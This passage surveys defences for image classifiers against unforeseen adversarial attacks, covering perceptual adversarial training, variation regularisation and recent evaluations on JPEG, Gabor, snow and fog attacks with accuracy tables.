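Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prepare a model for many attacks at once by training it on changes that people would hardly notice. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves the same nested problem as PGD training, but with a limit on LPIPS instead of an Lp budget. The features that LPIPS compares come from the network being trained in one version of PAT and from a fixed AlexNet in the other.

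Laidlaw and colleagues used experiments with people to set the strengths of their test attacks. Participants saw the original and the altered picture for one second each, with a short blank in between, and judged whether the two were the same. This let the researchers compare attacks at roughly equal visibility, which few studies of frequency attacks have done. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives the share of pictures classified correctly under all five of the L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks.

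| Training | Clean | JPEG attack | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 12.3 |
| JPEG attack | 84.8 | 74.8 | 0.1 |
| PAT with its own features | 72.6 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 55.9 | 25.5 |

PAT more than doubled the share of pictures classified correctly under every attack, but it did no better than L2 training against JPEG, the only frequency attack in the test. Its advantage came mainly on the warping and recolouring attacks. Training on the JPEG attack itself gave the best protection against JPEG but left only 1.8% accuracy under the L2 attack. Robustness therefore carried over much better from L2 to JPEG than from JPEG to L2.

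### Variation regularisation

Another approach penalises a model during training if small permitted changes cause large changes in its features. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define the variation of a feature extractor $h$ under a set of permitted changes $N$ as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

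Suppose a picture has the features (2, 1), and the only permitted changes turn them into (2, 3) or (−1, −1). The two altered versions are 5 apart, farther than either is from the original, so the variation for this picture is 5. Variation regularisation multiplies this distance by a weight and adds the result to the loss in adversarial training.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that if a model's features vary little under an unforeseen attack, its loss under that attack can't be much higher than its loss under the attack used in training. A defender can't measure variation under an unknown attack, so the argument also assumes that low variation under the known attack limits variation under the unknown one. Their definition also requires the unforeseen attack to permit every change that the training attack permits, and more. Snow doesn't meet this requirement because it can't produce most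 small L2 changes. For snow and fog, the theory gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT with and without variation regularisation on 100 ImageNet classes. L2 training had a UA2 of 25.0%, PAT 26.2%, and PAT with variation regularisation 29.5%. Adding the regularisation lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. PAT's advantage over L2 training is small here, but it looks larger in the paper's main text, which gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained model.

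### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark's core attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained against a single Lp attack. They compared variation regularisation with their own method, adversarial L2 regularisation, which penalises the distance between the model's outputs for the clean picture and for its most disruptive altered version. In the example above, that distance would be 3.6 instead of 5. An alternative that needs less computation penalises changes in the output caused by random Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

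| Training | Clean | JPEG | Gabor | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 24.6 |
| L2 with variation regularisation | 90.0 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 29.1 |
| L2 with adversarial L2 regularisation | 89.6 | 66.8 | 65.6 | 28.7 |
| L2 with Gaussian noise | 86.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| L∞ | 85.5 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 36.8 |
| L∞ with variation regularisation | 82.6 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 39.2 |
| L∞ with adversarial L2 regularisation | 83.2 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 37.9 |
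| L∞ with Gaussian noise | 80.7 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 35.8 |

Regularisation helped only modestly against the JPEG, Gabor and snow attacks. With L2 training, variation regularisation raised average accuracy over twelve attacks from 44.3% to 48.9%, but only about a seventh of the gain came from these three, while half came from warping and recolouring. The random-noise penalty produced the largest improvement in the table, 8 points against Gabor noise.

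L∞ training was 12 points better than L2 training against snow but 10 points worse against JPEG. The first ImageNet-UA paper's advice to use L2 training as the baseline is therefore sound for frequency attacks like JPEG, but not necessarily for snow. On ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues' two ResNet-50s had almost equal accuracy under snow.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also studied what a defender can do once an attack becomes known. They briefly trained networks on a new attack after training them against another. This can weaken the original protection, so they measured the share of pictures still classified correctly under each of the two attacks. Adding their regularisation raised this share by 7.85 percentage points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet for a network trained first on L2 attacks and then on snow. Because the network has trained on snow, the gain reflects how quickly a defender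 can adapt rather than how well the original training generalises.

The recent evidence on fog concerns defences that clean the image. Zhuang and colleagues tested their 2026 fog attack on aerial photographs that were smoothed before reaching a DenseNet-121 network. The fog attack still succeeded 68.3% of the time, while the success rate of AutoAttack fell to 22.8% and that of PGD to 23.8%. The test doesn't show how an adversarially trained network would perform.

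The pretrained models in ImageNet-UA date from 2023 or earlier. Newer results for large models, such as Wani and colleagues' results on frequency bands and Hu and colleagues' on rain, come from separate studies that used different images, tasks and limits. Their figures therefore can't be compared with each other or with the benchmark scores.
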